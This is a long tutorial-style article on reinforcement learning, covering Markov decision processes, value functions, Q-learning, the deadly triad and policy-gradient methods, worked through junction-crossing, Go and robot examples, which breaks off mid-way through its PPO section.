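# How reinforcement learning works in AlphaGo, self-driving cars and robots, and where its assumptions fail

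## What problem does reinforcement learning solve, and what does it assume?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act so that it collects as much numerical reward as possible. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, single out two features: the learner has to discover which actions bring reward by trying them, and an action can affect every later reward as well as the next one. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning to evaluate positions in 1959, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon did the same for backgammon with a neural network in the early 1990s. Reinforcement learning became widely known in March 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Engineers have since trained driving software and walking robots with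 largely the same methods.

Treating Go, driving and walking as one mathematical problem requires some simplification, which leads to much of the trouble these systems later run into.

### The vocabulary, at one junction

Suppose a self-driving car has to turn across oncoming traffic at a junction without lights. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, here a program that chooses between two *actions* every second, waiting or going. The *environment* is everything else. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, counts anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, so the car's own engine, brakes and cameras belong to it along with the road and the other drivers. Wear on a brake pad is therefore a change in the environment.

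The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the position and speed of a cyclist hidden behind a parked van. The *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, such as the camera images. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, which is always a single number. Suppose the engineers choose −1 for each second of waiting, +10 for clearing the junction and −100 for a collision. An *episode* is one run, from arriving at the junction to clearing it or crashing, after which training starts again at a new junction. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions.

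The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later rewards usually counted for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the car waits twice and then goes, the rewards are −1, −1 and +10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. One more second of waiting at the start would lower it to −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, because any return equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. Value functions, which are learned predictions of the return, depend on this identity.

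Discounting also keeps the sums finite. A robot with a long working life has no natural last step, so an undiscounted sum of its rewards could grow without limit. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

### The Markov decision process

The formal version of this set-up is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a rule for rewards, and the discount factor. Sutton and Barto fold the two rules into one function:

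p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

This is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and reward r. For any s and a, the probabilities of all outcomes add to 1. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return, where the policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing a in s.

The right-hand side contains only the latest state and action. The Markov property means that once those two are known, anything that happened earlier makes no difference. The textbook chapter treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. A list of car positions doesn't include enough, since two cars at the same spot may be moving at different speeds. Adding the speeds largely fixes this. The current Go board isn't enough either, because the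 ko rule forbids certain moves that would recreate an earlier position. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games, therefore also takes past boards as input, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these let the network detect ko.

The function p also does not change over time, so the same action in the same state has the same consequences on the first day and the thousandth. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the stationarity assumption and lists it with the Markov assumption as the two on which the model rests. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a less familiar simplification, which is that the environment in an MDP changes only after the agent has acted. This is true of a Go board while the program calculates, but not of a road, where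 oncoming traffic keeps moving.

### When the sensors do not show the state

A task is *partially observable* when the observation leaves out part of the state that matters. Suppose one parked van in ten hides a cyclist, and a hidden cyclist has an even chance of riding out in any given second. When the car arrives, the probability of a hidden cyclist is 10%. If nobody appears in the first second, it falls to about 5.3%, and after another second with no cyclist, to about 2.7%. The camera image can be identical at all three moments, so a policy can't tell them apart from the current image alone and needs the history as well.

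The usual formalism is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds an observation function O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the true state is s. An agent can then track a *belief state*, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything it has observed and done so far, like the percentages for the cyclist. Belief states have the Markov property, so in principle the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary MDP over belief states. But updating them exactly requires a complete model of the environment, and the method scales poorly, so Sutton and Barto do not recommend it for artificial intelligence.

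Engineers mostly use simpler methods. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes two common ones. One is to include recent history in the input, as the Atari-playing program DQN did by stacking four video frames. The other is to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Both often help, but Sutton and Barto warn that long-term predictions can degrade dramatically when the state falls even slightly short of the Markov property.

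### Learning from reward and learning from examples

A company with thousands of hours of recorded human driving could train a self-driving car without a reward function. In supervised learning, the most widely used kind of machine learning, the training data pair each situation with a correct answer, and the program learns to reproduce the answers and extend them to new cases. *Behaviour cloning* applies this method to actions, using the situations a human driver faced and what the driver did in each. Because the program learns from recordings, training causes no crashes.

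Reinforcement learning differs first in where the data come from. A cloning data set exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning the agent's own actions decide which situations come next, so each change in the policy also changes the data. A car that always waits gathers plenty of experience of waiting and none of crossing. (A cloned policy meets a related problem once it is driving, when its small errors lead to situations that the human recordings lack.)

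Reward may also arrive long after the action that earned it. A collision in the middle of the junction may be due to a decision two seconds earlier, but the reward of −100 doesn't identify that decision. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines this *credit assignment* problem as working out how much particular states and actions contributed to the final reward, and ranks it among the hardest parts of learning to make decisions in sequence. Go is an extreme case because a long game produces a single result. AlphaGo Zero's training data label every position with the game's final outcome, +1 or −1, even positions where the eventual winner had nearly lost. These labels are therefore noisy, and the noise averages out only over a great many games.

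The advantage of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to know the correct action. The designers of a Go program only need to recognise a win, so the program can find moves that no human would have given it as an example.

Finding such moves takes *exploration*. If the car's first attempt to cross ends in a collision, its estimate for "go" drops to −100, while waiting forever gives a discounted reward of −10. A car that always takes the action with the best estimate will then never move again, so it will never learn that most gaps are safe. A simple remedy is to take the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. Too little exploration leaves good actions undiscovered, and too much loses reward to bad ones. When outcomes are partly random, the agent must also try each action many times before its estimate is reliable. Sutton and Barto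 wrote in 2018 that decades of mathematical work had not resolved this trade-off. In a simulator, a bad action uses up computing time. On a real machine, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, exploratory actions have real consequences, and the agent has to behave safely while it is still learning.

A table of estimates would be enough for two actions and a handful of situations. There are too many possible camera images to list in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs.

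Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the score being improved. Backpropagation computes this list efficiently by working backwards through the layers. Each gradient step then moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and training repeats this many times. Because all situations share the same weights, a step taken for one junction also changes the output at others. This lets the network handle junctions it wasn't trained on, but it also means the output may be of little use at a junction very different from those in training.

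### Five assumptions

Whether a policy that did well in training will also do well in use depends on five assumptions:

1. The observations are sufficient. What reaches the policy, together with any memory it keeps, contains everything that matters for the choice.
2. The dynamics are unchanged. The same action in the same state has the same consequences, with the same probabilities, as it had in training.
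3. The other agents are familiar. Opponents, drivers and pedestrians behave like the ones in training.
4. The reward measures what the designers want, even for behaviour that they never thought of.
5. Training covers the situations that matter, including rare ones in which a mistake is expensive.

The boundaries between them are not sharp. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of wear in a robot's motors and joints, which the robot usually has no sensor for. This hidden wear can look like a world that changes over time or, in a fleet where each robot behaves a little differently, like randomness. If a sensor measured the wear, the wear would be part of the state and the dynamics would count as unchanged. So an engineer can often choose where to address the problem. Other road users could also go under dynamics, since an MDP treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment.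 They deserve their own line because people, unlike worn joints, adapt to the agent. A Go opponent, for example, can learn to exploit a program's habits.

The junction example shows why the assumption about reward matters more than it may seem. If the car goes at once and the chance of a collision is q, its expected return is 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. Waiting two seconds for a perfectly safe gap brings 6.2, so going at once has the higher expected return whenever q is below about 3.5%. These rewards therefore make it optimal to run a 3% risk of a crash to save two seconds, which no reasonable engineer would want. Lowering the threshold to one in a million would require a penalty of about 3.8 million. But at that level of risk, a collision happens about once in a million crossings, so fixing the reward leads to a problem of coverage, because the training data may not contain a single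 collision.

Coverage matters because the estimates depend on how often the agent visits each state. If an agent keeps a separate average for every state, the averages converge on the true values as the number of visits to each state grows without limit, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them even once, and the network has to estimate the values of the rest.

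Go, road traffic and a walking robot satisfy the five assumptions to very different degrees:

| Assumption | Go | Road traffic | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient observations | Yes, once past boards are in the input | No: hidden road users, unknown intentions | Partly: joint angles, but rarely wear or the firmness of the ground |
| Unchanged dynamics | Yes: fixed rules, and the board waits | Partly: weather, road layout and the car itself vary | No: parts wear, and simulators differ from the machine |
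| Familiar other agents | Only against opponents like those in training | No: driving habits differ by place, and people react to the car | Mostly not at issue if the robot works alone |
| Reward measures what the designers want | Yes: a win or a loss | Doubtful: safety, speed and comfort pull apart | Partly: forward motion is a stand-in for walking well |
| Training covers what matters | A tiny fraction of positions | No: the dangerous cases are rare | Partly: as far as the designers thought to vary conditions |

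The Go column is the most certain because the rules of the game determine most of it. The other two are rougher judgements and would vary with the particular car or robot. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues broadly support these judgements. They say the assumptions behind much of the research are "rarely satisfied in practice", and their nine obstacles to real-world use include partial observability, poorly specified rewards and delays in sensors and motors. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) adds worn, uncalibrated or broken sensors, which remain a problem even though algorithms have improved a good deal since.

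Researchers disagree about how seriously these assumptions limit reinforcement learning. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* concedes that the assumptions look restrictive but argues that many real problems are close enough to an MDP for the methods to work, and that variants such as the POMDP relax some of them. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) count AlphaGo among the celebrated results built on the traditional foundations, but object to those foundations for agents that must keep learning. Such agents can't reset the real world to a starting state, and the world is so much larger than any agent's model of it that it will appear to change unpredictably. Bowling and Elelimy would drop the split between training and testing and judge an agent by how it responds to the experience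 it actually has. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and their approach would make it harder to approve a car or a robot for use, because a policy that keeps learning may change after it passes its tests, unlike one that stops learning before them.

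## How does a system learn to predict how well it will do?

When the car reaches the junction, the rewards have yet to arrive, so it needs a value function to predict its return. The *state value* vπ(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π from there on. The *action value* qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards:

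vπ(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

qπ(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. Both values depend on the policy and the environment. For example, a gap in traffic is worth less to a car that tends to hesitate, and a value that was accurate on dry roads will be too high on ice.

### The Bellman equations

Suppose a safe gap opens with probability one half in each second, and the policy is to wait while the road is busy and go as soon as there is a gap. Waiting still costs 1 per second, clearing the junction brings 10, and γ is 0.9. A gap is then worth 10. The value x of a busy road is the reward for one second of waiting plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

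x = −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × x)

The unknown is on both sides, and solving for it gives about 6.36. Equations of this kind carry the name of Richard Bellman, who popularised them in 1957. In general, the value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the policy's actions and the environment's responses:

vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γvπ(s′)]

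A second version describes the best possible policy. It replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv∗(s′)]

q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ maxₐ′ q∗(s′, a′)]

An agent that knows q∗ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. It doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics, whereas an agent that knows only v∗ has to work out where each action would lead.

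*Dynamic programming* solves these equations by repeated substitution. Starting from a guess of 0 for the busy road, the right-hand side gives 3.5. Substituting 3.5 gives 5.08, substituting 5.08 gives 5.78, and the values approach 6.36. To find a good policy, the algorithm alternates between evaluating the current policy and changing it to choose the actions with the highest values. This requires the complete function p, which nobody has for a road, and enough time to go through the states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers thousands of years.

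### Learning from experience

*Monte Carlo* methods do without p. The agent finishes an episode, adds up the return G that followed each state, and moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards it. The step size α sets how far:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the end. After a single step, the agent uses the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next state in place of the full return:

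V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. After 25 minutes she is stuck in a jam and expects to need another 25. A TD learner would already raise the original estimate towards 50 minutes, while a Monte Carlo learner would have to wait until she got home to update it.

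A chain of three states shows the difference exactly. State A leads to B, B to C, and C to the end with a reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted, the step size is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0.

| After episode | TD: A | TD: B | TD: C | Monte Carlo: A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 each |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 each |

In the first episode, TD learning updates A from B and B from C while the estimates for B and C are still 0, so only C's estimate changes. The effect of the reward then moves back by one state per episode. If the reward came 200 steps after the start, the first state's estimate would stay at 0 for 199 episodes. If the agent instead stored the first episode and processed it backwards, all three estimates would rise in that episode, to 0.5 for C, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for A. Another remedy is the *n-step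 return*, which adds up n actual rewards before it bootstraps. With n = 2, B's estimate would also rise in the first episode.

Monte Carlo looks better here because nothing in the chain is random. In most tasks, a return depends on chance at every step until the end, so it varies a lot between episodes (high variance), although its average is correct. The TD target includes the randomness of only one step, so it varies less, but any error in V(s′) carries over into it (bias). Longer n-step returns reduce this bias but increase the variance.

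Sutton and Barto compare Monte Carlo and TD learning on eight recorded episodes. One goes from A to B and then ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B therefore has an estimated value of 3/4. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only episode through A returned nothing. TD learning, repeated on the same data until it settles, gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B. The Monte Carlo answer fits the record perfectly, but if the process is Markov, the TD answer will predict new episodes better. If arriving from A lowers the chance of a reward in B, the process isn't Markov, and 0 may well be right. TD learning therefore depends more on the assumption that observations are sufficient to predict what comes next.

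Temporal-difference methods have usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks with randomness, though Sutton and Barto knew of no proof that they must. AlphaGo's value network learned from the final results of games, as Monte Carlo methods do.

### Q-learning, and whose value it learns

To choose actions, an agent needs action values. Chris Watkins's *Q-learning*, from 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action and repeats five steps:

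1. In state s, choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. Take it, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Find the highest Q among the actions available in s′.
4. Form the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). If the episode has ended, the target is r alone.
5. Move Q(s, a) towards the target by the fraction α, and continue from s′.

Suppose the estimate for waiting on a busy road is 4. The car waits and a gap appears, and the best action now has an estimate of 10. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for waiting rises to 6.

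Taking the maximum in the target means assuming that the agent will act as well as it can from s′ onwards, even if its next action is random. Q-learning is therefore *off-policy*, which means it estimates the values of one policy from data that another policy produced. *On-policy* methods estimate the values of the policy that collects the data. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next in the target. With a table of values, Q-learning converges to q∗ whatever the agent does, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks suitably.

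Sutton and Barto compared Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −100 and sent the agent back to the start. Both agents took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the route along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that never acts at random, but its random actions sometimes took it over the cliff. Sarsa's values accounted for the random actions, so it learned a longer route away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

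### The deep Q-network

Off-policy learning can reuse old experience, which proved useful once neural networks replaced tables. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) combined Q-learning with a network that took the game's screen images as input. This *deep Q-network*, or DQN, kept past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay memory* and trained on small random samples from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would push the weights in one direction for long stretches. Random sampling breaks up these correlations. It also lets the network learn more than once from a rare event (*Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2015).

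The 2015 version of DQN added a *target network*, a separate copy of the network that computes the targets. Without it, the same network produces both the estimate and the target, so each update also shifts the target. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the copy as staying fixed for a set number of updates, after which the algorithm overwrites it with the current weights. DQN reached human-level scores on many Atari games and drew wide attention to deep reinforcement learning a year before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

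### The cost of taking a maximum

The maximum in Q-learning's target makes it systematically too high. If two actions are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 instead of 0. With ten such actions, it averages almost 1. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states.

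Overestimated values can change what an agent does. In one of Sutton and Barto's experiments, the agent could end the episode at once with zero reward, or move to a state with many actions whose rewards varied widely but each averaged −0.1. Q-learning at first strongly preferred the losing move, because some of the many noisy estimates always looked good. Even late in training, it made that move about 5% more often than optimal.

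*Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experience. When the algorithm updates Q₁, it uses Q₁ to pick the best next action and Q₂ to value it:

target = r + γQ₂(s′, argmaxₐ Q₁(s′, a))

Argmax means the action with the highest value. If Q₁ ranks an action highest because it overestimates that action by chance, Q₂ is no more likely than usual to overestimate it too. In the example with two worthless actions, the average target returns to 0, and in the textbook experiment the bias almost disappeared.

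*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that DQN substantially overestimates the value of actions in some Atari games. To reduce this, it adapted Double Q-learning into Double DQN, in which the current network picks the action and the target network estimates its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. One likely reason is that the target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors.

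### How estimates can grow without limit

With function approximation, the estimates can diverge, which is worse than settling too high. Sutton and Barto give an example with two states and a single weight w, where the estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is 0, so the correct weight is 0.

Start with w = 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, and update only the first state. Its target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 8 above its current value, so w rises to 10.8. But the second state's value has now risen as well, to 21.6, and the next error is 8.64. Each update multiplies w by

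1 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 1.08

After 100 updates, w is about 22,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w keeps growing whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

This growth in w comes from combining approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. If the values were stored in a table, the second state's value would stay at 20 and the first would settle at 18, which is wrong but finite. Without bootstrapping, a Monte Carlo target would be the actual return of 0, which would pull w down. An agent learning on-policy would update the second state every time it passed through. If that state leads to the end of the episode with reward 0, updating it multiplies w by 0.6, so one visit to each state multiplies w by about 0.65 and the error dies away. With off-policy data that contain seven or more updates of the first state for every update of the second, w grows again.

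Sutton and Barto call the combination the *deadly triad*. They also present Leemon Baird's counterexample, which has seven states and eight weights, so the approximator can represent the correct values exactly. The weights still diverge at any positive step size, even when the algorithm knows the dynamics and updates all the states together, without randomness. They converge if the algorithm instead updates each state in proportion to how often the policy being evaluated visits it, with nothing else changed.

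According to Sutton and Barto, any two of the three ingredients are safe without the third. But *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, says that two may be enough to cause instability. Sutton and Barto themselves mention contrived cases in which learning diverges with nonlinear approximators, such as neural networks, so the guarantee for on-policy learning is weaker than the simple example suggests.

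### How often it happens

DQN has all three ingredients, and its replay memory makes the data even more off-policy because the samples come from many older policies. Yet it learned to play. To find out why, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could be above 100 or below −100. Any estimate outside that range had to be wrong, and the paper called this *soft divergence*.

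No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning and about 10% of those with double Q-learning and a target network. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable weight, which lets the values recover. This suggests that the flexibility of deep networks helps them recover, but it doesn't show that they recover by the same mechanism.

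The amount of bootstrapping mattered most. Plain Q-learning with one-step targets showed soft divergence in 94% of runs, against 21% with ten-step returns. Sampling surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. With plain Q-learning, large networks diverged slightly more often than small ones (67% against 53%), although they were expected to diverge less because they might behave more like tables. The larger networks also achieved the best scores. Agents with impossible value estimates generally played badly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

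The runs were short, about 20 million frames each, and all used Atari games with limited rewards. They show that unlimited divergence is uncommon in this family of programs, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen. Target networks don't guarantee this either, and in the two-state example a target network only delays the divergence. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several off-policy algorithms in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, but they had to modify the target network's update and add a penalty on large weights, and their proofs cover linear approximators rather than deep networks.

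### Stable value learning at larger scale

Recent work is more concerned with why larger networks and more data help value learning less than they help other kinds of machine learning. One suspect is bias that builds up over long tasks. If every one-step target is too high by 0.1, the errors add up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measured this build-up in learning from fixed datasets, and found that larger models and lower learning rates did little or nothing to reduce it. The datasets covered the possible situations evenly, so gaps in the data are an unlikely explanation. (With ordinary recordings, such gaps add value errors of their own.)

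Several groups have changed the network or the training schedule instead. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists networks designed to favour simple functions, limits on how strongly each layer can amplify its input, and stronger penalties on large weights. It says these methods have made larger value networks workable, but that overfitting and instability remain. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) places the problem early in training, when the policy and therefore the data change fastest. Its method starts with small batches and moves to larger ones as the policy settles. This allowed stable training of bigger networks, though not yet of transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

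Divergence still occurs. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studies simulated walking tasks in which the algorithm makes many updates for each new piece of experience. In these tasks, growing value estimates are a sign that a run won't recover, whereas many of the Atari runs of 2018 did. The paper offers a rule for stopping such runs early, but the rule misses some failures, ends some runs needlessly, and helps only in the configurations used to calibrate it.

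Engineers can also avoid much of the problem by using on-policy learning. The essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* observes that most real-world successes of reinforcement learning have come from on-policy algorithms. This doesn't prove that off-policy learning can't scale, since on-policy methods also suit tasks where a simulator can generate new data quickly. On a physical robot, every new trial takes time and wears down the machine, so off-policy learning's ability to reuse old data is much more useful there.

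## How does a system learn which action to take?

Q-learning chooses an action by comparing the estimated values of all available actions. This is easy when the only options are waiting and going, but the four-legged robot ANYmal has 12 joints, and each accepts any target angle within a range. Even with ten settings per joint, there would be 10¹² combinations to compare at every step. *Policy-gradient* methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the policy's weights directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. One stage of AlphaGo's training used this approach, and most walking robots are trained this way too.

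### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy network and J(θ) for the expected return. An episode τ has probability P(τ) under the current policy and brings the return G(τ), so

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

summed over all possible episodes. To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient of J with respect to θ, written ∇J. Differentiating the sum gives Σ ∇P(τ) G(τ), which is no longer an average over episodes, so the agent can't estimate it by playing a few and averaging. An identity from calculus solves this. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

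∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) G(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a long product:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the π terms depend on θ, so the gradients of all the others are zero:

∇J = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The environment's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, so the method needs no model of the environment. The agent runs its policy, records what happens and differentiates only its own network. The reward, such as a win in Go, doesn't have to be differentiable either, because it enters the formula as a plain number.

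The environment still determines which episodes occur, so a gradient estimated in a simulator improves the policy for that simulator. The formula does not correct for a real robot with different dynamics.

The estimate becomes less noisy if each action's term includes only the rewards that come after it. An action can't influence earlier rewards, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that their contribution averages to zero. With that change, the result takes the form of the *policy-gradient theorem*:

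∇J = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ qπ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Here μ(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The gradient of μ doesn't appear in the theorem, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the theorem remarkable because it avoids this gradient, which would be very hard to compute.

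### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published the earliest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. As *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this was before anyone had stated the general theorem. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a whole episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each step t, add up the discounted rewards from then on to get the return Gₜ.
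3. For each step, compute ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen action more likely.
4. Change the weights by α Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over all steps, where α is the step size.
5. Discard the episode and start again with the new policy.

Behaviour cloning trains a network by following the gradient that makes a human driver's actions more likely. REINFORCE uses the same gradient for the agent's own actions, but multiplies it by how well they turned out. When the action is a joint angle, the network usually outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the agent draws the angle from that curve. If an angle slightly above the mean leads to a better result than usual, the mean moves up, so the agent doesn't need to compare all possible angles.

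### What a baseline does

REINFORCE is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose an agent has two actions with rewards 1 and 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the better action through the softmax function, which for two actions is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, both actions have probability 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one.

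With a step size of 1, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if the agent picks the better action and changes by −0.5 × 0 = 0 if it picks the worse one. The average update is 0.25. Subtracting a *baseline* of 0.5 from every reward makes the update 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the better action and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for the worse one. The average update is still 0.25, but the variance is zero.

The difference matters more when all the rewards are large. With rewards of 101 and 100, the updates without a baseline are +50.5 and −50. They still average 0.25, but a single draw of the worse action would make the better one so improbable that the agent would almost never try it again. A baseline of 100.5 brings both updates back to 0.25.

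Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1:

E[b ∇log π(a | s)] = b Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action, so b can differ from state to state. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that baselines often reduce variance, but they don't always. For example, if the policy already picks the better action 80% of the time, the average reward is 0.8. Using that as the baseline gives updates of 0.04 and 0.64, which vary more than the updates of 0.2 and 0 without a baseline.

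### Actor, critic and advantage

The usual baseline is the value of the current state, which a second network learns during training. The policy is then the *actor* and the value network the *critic*. Once training ends, the actor can work alone. Subtracting the state value from the action value gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state:

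A(s, a) = qπ(s, a) − vπ(s)

The agent has to estimate the advantage, and the simplest estimate is the TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). At the junction, a busy road had a value of 6.36 and a gap had a value of 10. If the car waits and a gap appears, the TD error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 6.36 = 1.64. If the road stays busy, it is −1.64. This policy always waits on a busy road, so the true advantage of waiting is 0, which is also the average of the two equally likely errors.

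As with TD and Monte Carlo learning, the one-step estimate has more bias and the full return minus V(s) has more variance. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed a compromise between the two, which adds up the TD errors δ with shrinking weights:

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the car waits twice and then goes, so that the TD errors are −1.64, +1.64 and 0. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of the first wait is −1.64. With λ = 1, it is −0.16, which is the return of 6.2 minus the predicted 6.36. With λ = 0.95, it is about −0.24. The longer sums are closer to the true advantage of 0 here only because a gap happened to appear during the second wait. Over many runs, they vary more than the one-step estimate does.

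Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because more data reduces variance but can't remove bias. A λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is wrong. If the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total reward, a discount factor γ below 1 adds bias however accurate the critic is. With γ = 0.99, effects more than about 100 steps away hardly count, and a simulated robot that acts every hundredth of a second takes 100 steps in one second.

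In the experiments, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for walking on two legs. For getting up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. One-step estimates performed poorly. The two-legged walker needed the equivalent of 5.8 days of continuous practice, which took about two hours to simulate.

### Proximal Policy Optimization

REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for a single update, because the formula requires episodes from the current policy. Making several updates on the same batch would save data, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) prevents this by limiting how far the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones, as measured by the KL divergence. But each update then requires solving a constrained optimization problem,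 which is slow and complicated.

*Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, replaces the constraint with a simpler objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the ratio between an action's new and old probability:

ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

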